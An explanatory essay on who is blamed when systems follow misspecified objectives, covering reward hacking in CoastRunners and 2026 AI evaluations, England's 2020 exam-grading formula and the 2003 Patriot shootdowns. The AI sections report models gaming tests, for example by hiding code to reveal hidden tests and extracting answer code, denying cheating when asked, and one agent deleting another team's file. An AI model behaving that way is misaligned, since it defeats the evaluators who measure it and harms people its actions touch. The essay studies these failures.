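# Who is blamed when an AI system does exactly what its objective rewarded

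## How a system can do what it was told and still cause harm

Developers give an AI system an objective, which may be a goal, a score, a rule or an instruction, and the system acts to meet it. The objective is misspecified if following it to the letter produces something the people who wrote it did not want. Blame for the resulting harm is hard to assign because the system did not malfunction, nobody misused it, and the people who wrote the objective can usually say truthfully that they meant something else. Engineers, armies, courts and regulators have reached different conclusions about who is responsible for such harm.

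The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Most players think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote that they had "assumed" the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, timing its passes to hit them again. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way on the track, the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

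Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The boat hurt nobody, but ten years later the same behaviour makes it harder to measure what AI systems can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR does this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks and working out the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows as cheating, and it detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. On one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about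 the hidden tests, and on another it extracted concealed source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways but did not endorse any of the results. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

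The rules of CoastRunners did not forbid the boat from circling. METR's definition of cheating, however, includes strategies that the task prohibits, so a coding model can raise its score by breaking its instructions. Whether that model did "what it was told" depends on whether the phrase refers to its instructions or to the objective it was scored on.

### What "objective" can mean

The word "objective" can refer to what people wanted, what they wrote down or rewarded, or what the system learned to pursue. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) call what the designer wants the ideal specification and what the designer builds into the system the design specification. Their example is a robot that moves a mug. Ideally, it moves the mug promptly and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and subtracts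 points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. Rudner and Toner call the behaviour people observe once the system is running the "revealed specification".

An investigator can see how a system behaves, but behaviour is an uncertain guide to what the system has learned to pursue. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a set of small text puzzles, including a safety test of whether a model will let itself be switched off. A version of the Chinese model Qwen did very well on this test, but when the researchers read its reasoning, they found that it had misread the board. It had taken the off-switch tile for an item to collect, walked straight into it, and concluded after the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up".

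The question of who is to blame when a system does exactly what its objective rewarded concerns the gap between what people wanted and what they wrote. Even then, it can be unclear who wrote the objective. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, retold the boat story as one about a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps along the way that makes a task easier to learn. In that version, researchers wrote a bad objective. By OpenAI's own account, the points were simply the game's, so its researchers borrowed an objective that the game's designers had written for human players and failed to check whether it suited a program. That is a different failing, and it makes the game's designers a second author of the objective.

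When a system follows a fixed formula, anyone can check whether it did what it was told by reading the formula and doing the calculation. For a system that learns, "what it was told" can mean several things. The reward shapes the system during training, but by the time someone uses it, a written instruction may have taken the reward's place. In METR's test, Sol could have followed the habits that earned reward in training, the wording of the task, or the evident purpose of the test, and these conflicted. METR believes that the exact wording of a task can change how often cheating appears.

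Çağatan and Zhao also rebuilt the boat race as a text grid and did not state the goal. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, repeatedly stepped on and off an arrow tile to collect its reward. It averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which went round the track as intended, averaged 24.07. The 2016 boat circled because circling earned the most reward, but GPT-5-mini went back and forth even though laps earned more, so it only partly did what its objective rewarded. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score for real progress rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told the goal.

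### Malfunction, misuse and the wrong lesson

Malfunction and misuse can look like misspecification from outside, but they implicate different people. In a malfunction, the system fails to behave as designed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) analyses an imagined collision at sea in which salt has degraded an autonomous ship's sensors, contributing to the crash. In misuse, a user turns a working system to a bad end, for instance by tricking a chatbot into helping with a chemical weapon. The testing company Gray Swan measures that danger separately from reward hacking in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model safety tests.

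A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is sound. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded the program only for finishing races, but every practice course had turned left. The program might have learned to turn left rather than to finish, and then failed on a course that turned right.

The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. Accurate sensors and honest users would not have got the CoastRunners boat out of its lagoon, and a better learning algorithm would have taken it there sooner. Only changing the objective, or having someone watching who could overrule it, would have sent the boat round the course.

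### Kinds of responsibility

People who argue over responsibility for AI often mean different things by the word. Porter and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at the University of York, sort these meanings with a scheme they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. An actor has it if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the event, even if it was not the main cause. In the boat case, OpenAI's researchers, the game's designers and the program all qualify. Blame and liability normally require causal responsibility, but Porter and colleagues insist that it does not establish either.

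Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. For misspecified objectives, the most important role is specifying what the system should do. Porter and colleagues observe that this usually falls to an engineer, though ideally operators, users and regulators would contribute. They also argue that it is fair to hold people to a role only if it is clear and feasible. For example, it would be unfair to make someone responsible for taking back control of a self-driving vehicle in under ten seconds, because a person cannot do that safely.

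Moral responsibility includes answerability and blame. People are answerable for an act when they owe others an explanation of it. They are to blame if they also fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. An engineer may owe a full account of why a reward took the form it did, and that account may show that the engineer did nothing blameworthy. Such an account can be hard to get. METR published its findings on Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, and it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

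Legal liability is the duty to pay or be punished. Negligence is the main basis for civil-wrong claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act. Strict liability does not require fault, so a manufacturer may have to pay for a dangerous product however careful it was. This includes products with a design defect, which is a flaw present in every unit even when each is made as intended. A company can therefore owe money for a harm even if no one in it deserves blame.

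### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for praising or blaming a person for an action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, 2018). The person must have had enough control over the action, which on one common reading means they could have done otherwise, and must have known enough about what they were doing and its consequences. Porter and colleagues phrase the second condition in terms of what the person could reasonably have foreseen, which allows blame for careless ignorance. Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, but courts and engineers tend to ask about the two separately.

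Clark and Amodei chose the game and the reward, and could have chosen differently. They suggest in their post that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the program from going round in circles. But they chose none of the boat's moves, and reinforcement learning is useful precisely because nobody has to choose them. One can therefore accuse or defend them, depending on whether one asks about their control over the conditions or over the particular act.

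Developers today have more control than that. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), found that simple hardening of the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or nearly nine-tenths, without hurting performance on the tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan figures from late 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while those running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. A gap that wide on one test is decent evidence that developers' training choices matter, and it weakens the excuse that reward hacking just happens. But METR's caution about Sol, that a future model showing far fewer faults may have learned to hide them, also applies to the low figures.

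Knowledge is the harder condition. Clark and Amodei did not know about the lagoon, but they knew the general problem by December 2016, since their post refers readers to a longer treatment in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei had written with other colleagues. Whether they could have foreseen the result depends on how one describes it. They could hardly have foreseen that the boat would circle in a lagoon, but it was a fair guess, for anyone who had looked at how the game awards points, that a program might collect them without finishing. Porter and colleagues remark that how people describe an event often influences where they place responsibility for it, and the two sides in a dispute have good reason to describe it differently.

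Developers can still say that they did not foresee a particular harm, but it gets harder each year for them to say that the kind of harm surprised them. NIST, the US government's standards institute, now writes that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged instances of cheating in GPT-5.6's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release.

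Some misspecifications are slow and subtle, and become apparent only after a long period or at large scale. Rudner and Toner consider these the more worrying kind for policymakers. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to discover this.

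### Who can be blamed

The developer builds the system and usually writes the reward. The deployer puts the system into service, perhaps for a purpose the developer never considered. The user gives it a task, and the operator supervises it while it runs. OpenAI filled all these roles for the boat, which is one reason the case is so simple. A user's request is also an objective, and it can harm people who had no part in it. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

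Somebody may also have set the policy that the objective expresses. Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* recounts an anecdote in which researchers ask an AI system for a railway network with the least risk of collisions, and the system halts every train. Better programming for the same goal would not have helped, because the mistake was asking only for safety. If a ministry had set that target, the ministry could also be blamed.

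The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, files the boat under a risk category that presents "AI" as the main cause. This is defensible as a statement about causes, but on the standard view, which Porter and colleagues share, present AI systems are not moral agents and so cannot be blamed. Porter and colleagues also warn that talk of handing responsibility to a machine can help people escape their own. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler, and began hoarding the litter and tearing off small pieces to earn more. Few people would blame the dolphin. Unlike a dolphin, a language model can be asked to explain itself, but its answers are poor evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that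 when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. When no person meets the conditions of control and knowledge either, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

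## England's 2020 exam grades: a formula that met its target

Most pupils in England sit GCSE exams at 16, and many go on to take A-levels at 18, which are graded from A* to E, with U for a fail. Universities offer places largely on A-level results. On 18 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that schools would close to most children and that the summer's exams would not take place. More than a million pupils had been due to sit them. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told the chief regulator of Ofqual, which oversees exams in England, that he had considered postponing the exams. He explained that nobody knew how long the epidemic would last, and that late results would have disrupted the next school year too.

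Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that Ofqual had advised Williamson to hold the exams with pupils spaced apart. Its second choice was to hold them later, and its third was to calculate grades without exams (Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). Williamson chose the third option. In a letter of 31 March, he gave Ofqual a formal direction that contained the objective. Pupils should receive results based on their schools' judgement of their ability, and Ofqual should standardise those judgements across schools and ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would have due regard to this, and opened a consultation on how to do it.

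Schools sent in a grade for each pupil in each subject, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. The grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the technical report Ofqual published on A-level results day. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

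### The formula

Ofqual's model was a fixed statistical formula and not a learning system, which makes it the clearest case of a system doing what its authors asked: anyone who has a school's figures can redo the sums. For each school and subject, the model predicted what share of pupils would reach each grade:

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

Here k is a grade and j is a school. The other symbols are:

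- Pₖⱼ: the predicted share of the school's 2020 pupils who get grade k or better
- cₖⱼ: the share of its pupils who got grade k or better in recent years (three years for A-levels)
- qₖⱼ: the share of its 2020 pupils who would get grade k or better if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results
- pₖⱼ: the same calculation for the school's pupils in the earlier years
- rⱼ: the share of pupils whose earlier exam results the exam boards could trace, taking the lower of the figures for 2020 and for the past years

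The model started with the school's past grades and adjusted them up or down if the new class had better or worse GCSEs than previous classes. In Ofqual's example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had got an A*. Based on their GCSEs, 6.5 per cent of the new class would be expected to get one, compared with 5.2 per cent of the past pupils. The model added 89 per cent of that difference to the school's past figure, which raised the prediction to 7.9 per cent.

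The exam boards then used the teachers' rankings to assign the predicted grades to individual pupils. A pupil reached a grade if (rank − 0.5) ÷ n was no greater than P, where n is the number of pupils in the class and P is the predicted share of the class at that grade or above. With 35 pupils, that gave A*s to the top three. Finally, the boards turned each pupil's position into a notional mark and set national grade boundaries to fit a prediction for the whole country. This could still change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

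Now take an invented school that enters 30 pupils for an A-level in which it has had no A* for three years, so c is 0. Judging by their GCSEs, 2.0 per cent of its past pupils should have got one, so p is 2.0 per cent. This year's class is much the same, except for one girl whose GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally. In Ofqual's sample table, 36.1 per cent of pupils in that top tenth got an A*. She therefore adds roughly a third of an A* to what the class should achieve, and q comes to 3.1 per cent. If the boards can trace everyone's GCSEs, r is 1 and the prediction is:

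P = 0 + 1 × (3.1% − 2.0%) = 1.1%

Her teachers give her an A* and rank her first. But (1 − 0.5) ÷ 30 is 1.7 per cent, which is more than 1.1 per cent, so she gets an A at best unless the national step raises her grade. A larger class would not have helped, because the rule awarded an A* only when the class had built up at least half of one, and one outstanding pupil contributed only about a third. The calculation did not use her teachers' A*, and it used her own GCSEs only as part of the class's profile.

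### Small classes

A school's record is a poor guide when only a handful of pupils have taken a subject, so Ofqual made an exception for small entries. It measured the size of each entry by the harmonic mean (an average that leans towards the smaller figure) of this year's number of pupils and the total for the past years. Pupils received their teachers' grades if the result was below 5 and the formula's grades if it was above 15. In between, Ofqual blended the two on a sliding scale. For example, a school with six pupils a year in a subject would score 9, and its teachers' grades would carry 60 per cent of the weight.

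Since teachers' grades were generous, this favoured subjects and schools with small classes. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools fell below the lower threshold, compared with 9 per cent in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach large groups. Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, admitted that Ofqual knew about this beforehand but could find no solution. He also argued that private schools would have had a bigger advantage if Ofqual had left all the teachers' grades unchanged. Ofqual considered marking larger schools down to compensate, but rejected the idea because their pupils would then have got worse grades than the statistics predicted. Partly for this reason, the formula slightly overshot its target. Across England,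 the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 27.6 per cent in 2020.

### Results and withdrawal

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, about 281,000 out of 718,276. It lowered 35.6 per cent of the total by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. It raised 2.2 per cent and left the rest unchanged.

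Pupils, parents and teachers protested at once. Christian Wakeford, an MP on the Education Committee, described a college where more than 70 per cent of students had been marked down, and straight-A students who had received Ds or even Us. Scotland had had the same problem days earlier. Williamson first responded by letting pupils appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August, having agreed them, by Taylor's account, with Williamson's office. That evening Williamson rang to say the rules were not government policy, and Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock and took them down. On Sunday Ofqual concluded that it had to use the teachers' grades, and on Monday the government announced the change. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils received whichever was higher, the teacher's grade or the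 calculated one. In the end A and A* grades rose by 13 percentage points, according to the *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020).

Pupils suffered most of the harm. The reversal restored many of their grades, but Taylor acknowledged that it had disrupted university admissions and would affect the following year's applicants, who had to compete with pupils who had deferred. Some private candidates, who study without a school, got no grade and had to wait for exams in the autumn.

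### The "mutant algorithm"

On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that "your grades were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020) reported. He had previously called the calculated grades "robust" and "dependable", The London Economic noted. By calling the algorithm a mutant, Johnson was in effect alleging that it had malfunctioned. When the MP Ian Mearns asked Ofqual's witnesses at what point the algorithm had mutated, Michelle Meadows, its director of research, answered, "I don't believe that the algorithm ever mutated." Ofqual's technical report supports her, as it described the A-level results as evidence of the approach "operating as intended". Taylor still maintained this in September, after the model had been dropped.

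Williamson's account shifted. In the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August*, he wrote that the exam boards had standardised the grades "in line with my Direction of 31 March". By 1 September, in his *2020 Statement on the Education System* to the House of Commons, he said "the independent regulator Ofqual" had put the system in place. Collier had resigned by then, and The London Economic reported Williamson's denial that he had forced her out. Williamson kept his post, but the department's most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, lost his because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership", The Canary reported. In FE News' *Boris Johnson and the ‘mutant algorithm’*, Kevin Courtney, joint leader of the National Education Union, called it "brazen" of Johnson to shrug off a disaster his own government had created.

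Courtney was largely right, though the objective came from both the education secretary and Ofqual. Taylor told the committee that the education secretary decides policy and Ofqual implements it, and he accepted that Ofqual was entirely responsible for the algorithm's design. The harms can be divided the same way, into those that came from the policy and those that came from the design.

Williamson's target explains why so many grades had to fall. Teachers had put 37.7 per cent of entries at A or above, against 25.2 per cent the year before. To keep to the earlier profile, any method would have had to lower at least a third of those entries to below an A. Williamson asked for grades to be standardised across schools, and a school's record is an obvious basis for doing so, but he had not told Ofqual to judge pupils by the results of earlier pupils at the same school. Ofqual tested 11 or 12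 models and picked this one, so the girl in the example would have had reason to complain about Ofqual as well as the minister. Ofqual also made the exception for small classes.

Taylor conceded that Ofqual could have rejected the direction it was given, but had decided that following it was best for pupils. By law, Ofqual's grades must be valid, keep standards steady from year to year and command public confidence, and Taylor said it could refuse a direction that plainly contradicted those duties.

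Both Ofqual and ministers knew of the risks before the results came out. On 16 March Ofqual warned ministers that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to adjust teachers' estimates in a way that was fair to everyone. A paper for ministers on 1 May raised the risk of widespread dissatisfaction. On 7 August, six days before the results, Ofqual briefed the prime minister's office on the risk to pupils who stood out from the rest of their school. Ofqual estimated that these anomalies affected about 0.2 per cent of grades and said it could not tell in advance which ones to change, so it relied on appeals. But Williamson's direction had asked for appeals that checked whether the process "used the right data and was correctly applied". Such appeals could correct a malfunction but could not help a pupil whom a correctly applied formula had marked down. Ofqual later let schools appeal on behalf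 of these pupils, but schools would have had to do so after the grades came out, with university places at stake.

### Whether any method could have been fair

Taylor's main defence was that a better algorithm would not have saved the policy. He asked the committee to imagine 1,000 pupils who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 of them miss it in the exam. Without an exam, somebody has to choose the 200, and each of the 1,000 can reasonably claim to have been an A-grade pupil.

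This arithmetic is hard to fault, and it counts heavily against the target. It is a weaker defence of Ofqual's formula, because it shows that some pupils had to lose but not which ones. Ofqual answered that its model had predicted grades most accurately in tests on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of the predictions were within one grade of the real result. But a one-grade error can lose someone a university place, and the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, put the rate of exact matches at about 60 per cent. The tests also assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, and Meadows agreed that there would inevitably be some errors.

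Taylor also pointed to Scotland, where the model gave more weight to teachers' grades but the public liked the results no better. That is decent evidence about what people would accept, but he did not settle whether Scotland's method was fairer to a strong pupil in a weak school. Replacing the formula also put some pupils at a disadvantage. Some schools had marked cautiously, with their past results in mind, so their pupils now had lower grades than similar pupils elsewhere.

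"The blame lies with us collectively," Taylor wrote, meaning everyone who had failed to find a method that satisfied both the public and the minister. Later reviews did not assign blame much more precisely. In November 2020 the committee wrote to Williamson with serious concerns about Ofqual's independence, accountability and transparency, according to WiredGov's *Education Committee writes to Secretary of State on cancellation of summer exams* (2020). FE Week reported that the department had still not handed over its papers on the decision to cancel exams, so the MPs could examine the regulator's part more closely than the minister's. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (March 2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation found that regulators in all four UK nations had used broadly similar methods, which makes it harder to blame the failure on something peculiar to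 Ofqual's code. The same office warned in *Securing public confidence in algorithms* that the public may turn against an algorithm however "right" it is.

Williamson was still education secretary in February 2021, when he told Ofqual that teachers would decide that summer's grades (Department for Education, *Direction issued to Ofqual*, 2021). *The school grading drama unfolds in five acts*, a commentary from the Higher Education Policy Institute, described this as "passing the buck to teachers".

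## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and blame on the nearest operator

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks an object in the air, its computer classifies the object, and the soldiers at the console can hold fire if they doubt the classification. Ofqual's formula had no operator who could overrule it for a single pupil before results day. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The soldiers were the easiest to blame because they were the last people who could have prevented the shootdowns.

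### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the object with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

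The computer had applied its rules correctly. It identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rules were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it.

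The crew also knew very little about what else was in the sky. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. FlightGlobal reported that the system was "operating in autonomous mode". The board meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and soldiers, not the computer, launched the missile.

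Eleven days later, on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying one of two F/A-18s back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. But they were all misreading the same aircraft, so the agreement should have counted for much less than it did.

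Accounts differ on who decided to fire. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a 2004 news report, quotes the investigators, who wrote that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wrote in his book *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was set to fire automatically, so its missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. If he is right, the soldiers had in effect already fired when they thought they were only preparing to.

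The Tornado shootdown is the better example of a weapon following its rules. The published summary on White's death did not explain why his jet looked like a much faster missile, so a malfunction may have contributed. CNAS (2017), a Washington think-tank, attributes the two shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

### What the inquiries found

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Five concerned the Patriot and how the US Army ran it: the classification rules, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The sixth was a fault in the Tornado's own IFF, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The other two were air routes planned without taking account of where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

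Neither crew's conduct was on the list. The Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement, which the board criticised as too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The Army's training had not concentrated on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. It had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", so it would be odd to blame them for trusting it.

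American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, also found no negligence by the Patriot crew but traced the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. Nobody faced charges or discipline. The American account thus stressed a fault in a British aircraft, while most of the factors on the British list were American. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament when presenting the board's findings that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004).

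The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record across the whole war. Most of its report is secret, but the public summary identifies three shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly. Patriot batteries and other air-defence systems did not share enough information. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but its crews did not face one.

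The Patriot's broad rules were badly suited to Iraq. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots also wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft. That is roughly one for every 20,000 flights, but it means two of the eleven engagements were against friends. Broad rules make sense when most of the objects in the sky are missiles and a missed one may kill many people, but they are dangerous when almost all of the objects are friendly aircraft.

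Military planners could have foreseen much of this. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had failed in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that the problem never got enough support to be fixed properly. The people best placed to know about the danger therefore worked far from the console. Neither public summary identifies who chose the classification rules.

Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted over White's death either. His father, Dennis White, a former combat pilot, did not want any. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he told the Post. Headline writers mostly blamed equipment. The Register quoted a minister in its title, *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004), and Fox News ran *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

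The families had little prospect of winning compensation in American courts. The US Supreme Court held in *Feres* (1950) that service members cannot sue the government for injuries arising from their service, and federal law separately excludes claims over combat in wartime. In *Boyle* (1988) the court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects if they built what the government had approved and warned it of the dangers they knew about. A civilian manufacturer would have found it much harder to keep a dispute over such broad target-classification rules out of court.

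The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. That is sensible, but it also gives operators more to be blamed for. Mistaken shootdowns have continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy referring to "appropriate accountability actions" over this and other losses. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets during Iranian attacks. All six aircrew survived.

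### How military law assigns responsibility

Killing an ally by mistake is not normally a war crime, because the law on targeting mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight. If the aircraft descending into Kuwait had been an airliner, the case would show how the law treats a weapon that follows bad rules.

The Patriot crew would probably not be guilty of a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person must usually intend the forbidden result or know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The crew meant to destroy a missile. Some courts have accepted recklessness for certain war crimes, but soldiers who fire at what their equipment identifies as a missile, after trying to check, are hardly reckless.

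Command responsibility seems more promising. It makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, but its military accepts a version of the doctrine. The "should have known" standard is worth applying to the Patriots because, by 2 April, American commanders had known for eleven days that a Patriot could mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

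Command responsibility applies when commanders fail to control subordinates who commit crimes. The crew committed no crime, and a computer is not a subordinate who can commit one. A general could therefore have known all about the faulty rules and still not fall under the doctrine. Prosecutors would need some other charge against the general, such as launching an attack knowing that it would hit civilians, or neglect of duty under the armed forces' own code.

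States are easier to hold responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the conduct of a country's armed forces counts as the country's own, so a state can be responsible for a breach of international law whether or not any individual is guilty. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study that traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, includes the Vincennes and the Patriots among its cases.

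When a weapon follows its rules, it also makes the most sense for the state to bear the cost, because the state approves the rules, trains the crews and decides where to send them. But taxpayers then pay while no official has to explain the choice of rules. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the war crimes of an autonomous weapon, but investigators could at least identify particular human decisions that made the Patriot shootdowns more likely.

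### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. As revised in January 2023, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. It also calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can readily understand, all of which could have helped the Patriot crews. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a job close to the Patriot's.

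It also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement. The crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement, so the duty would have done more good in 2003 if it had been applied to the people who wrote those rules.

Countries have been negotiating over the same problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. The treaty's expert group wrote in a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states would have to place autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. They should also limit where and for how long a weapon operates, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's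 output too readily.

The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It might not have covered the Tornado shootdown, since soldiers launched the missile, though it could have covered the shootdown of White's plane if Scharre's account is right. Yet the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied heavily on the computer's classification, and having a person fire the missile did little to correct it.

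The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

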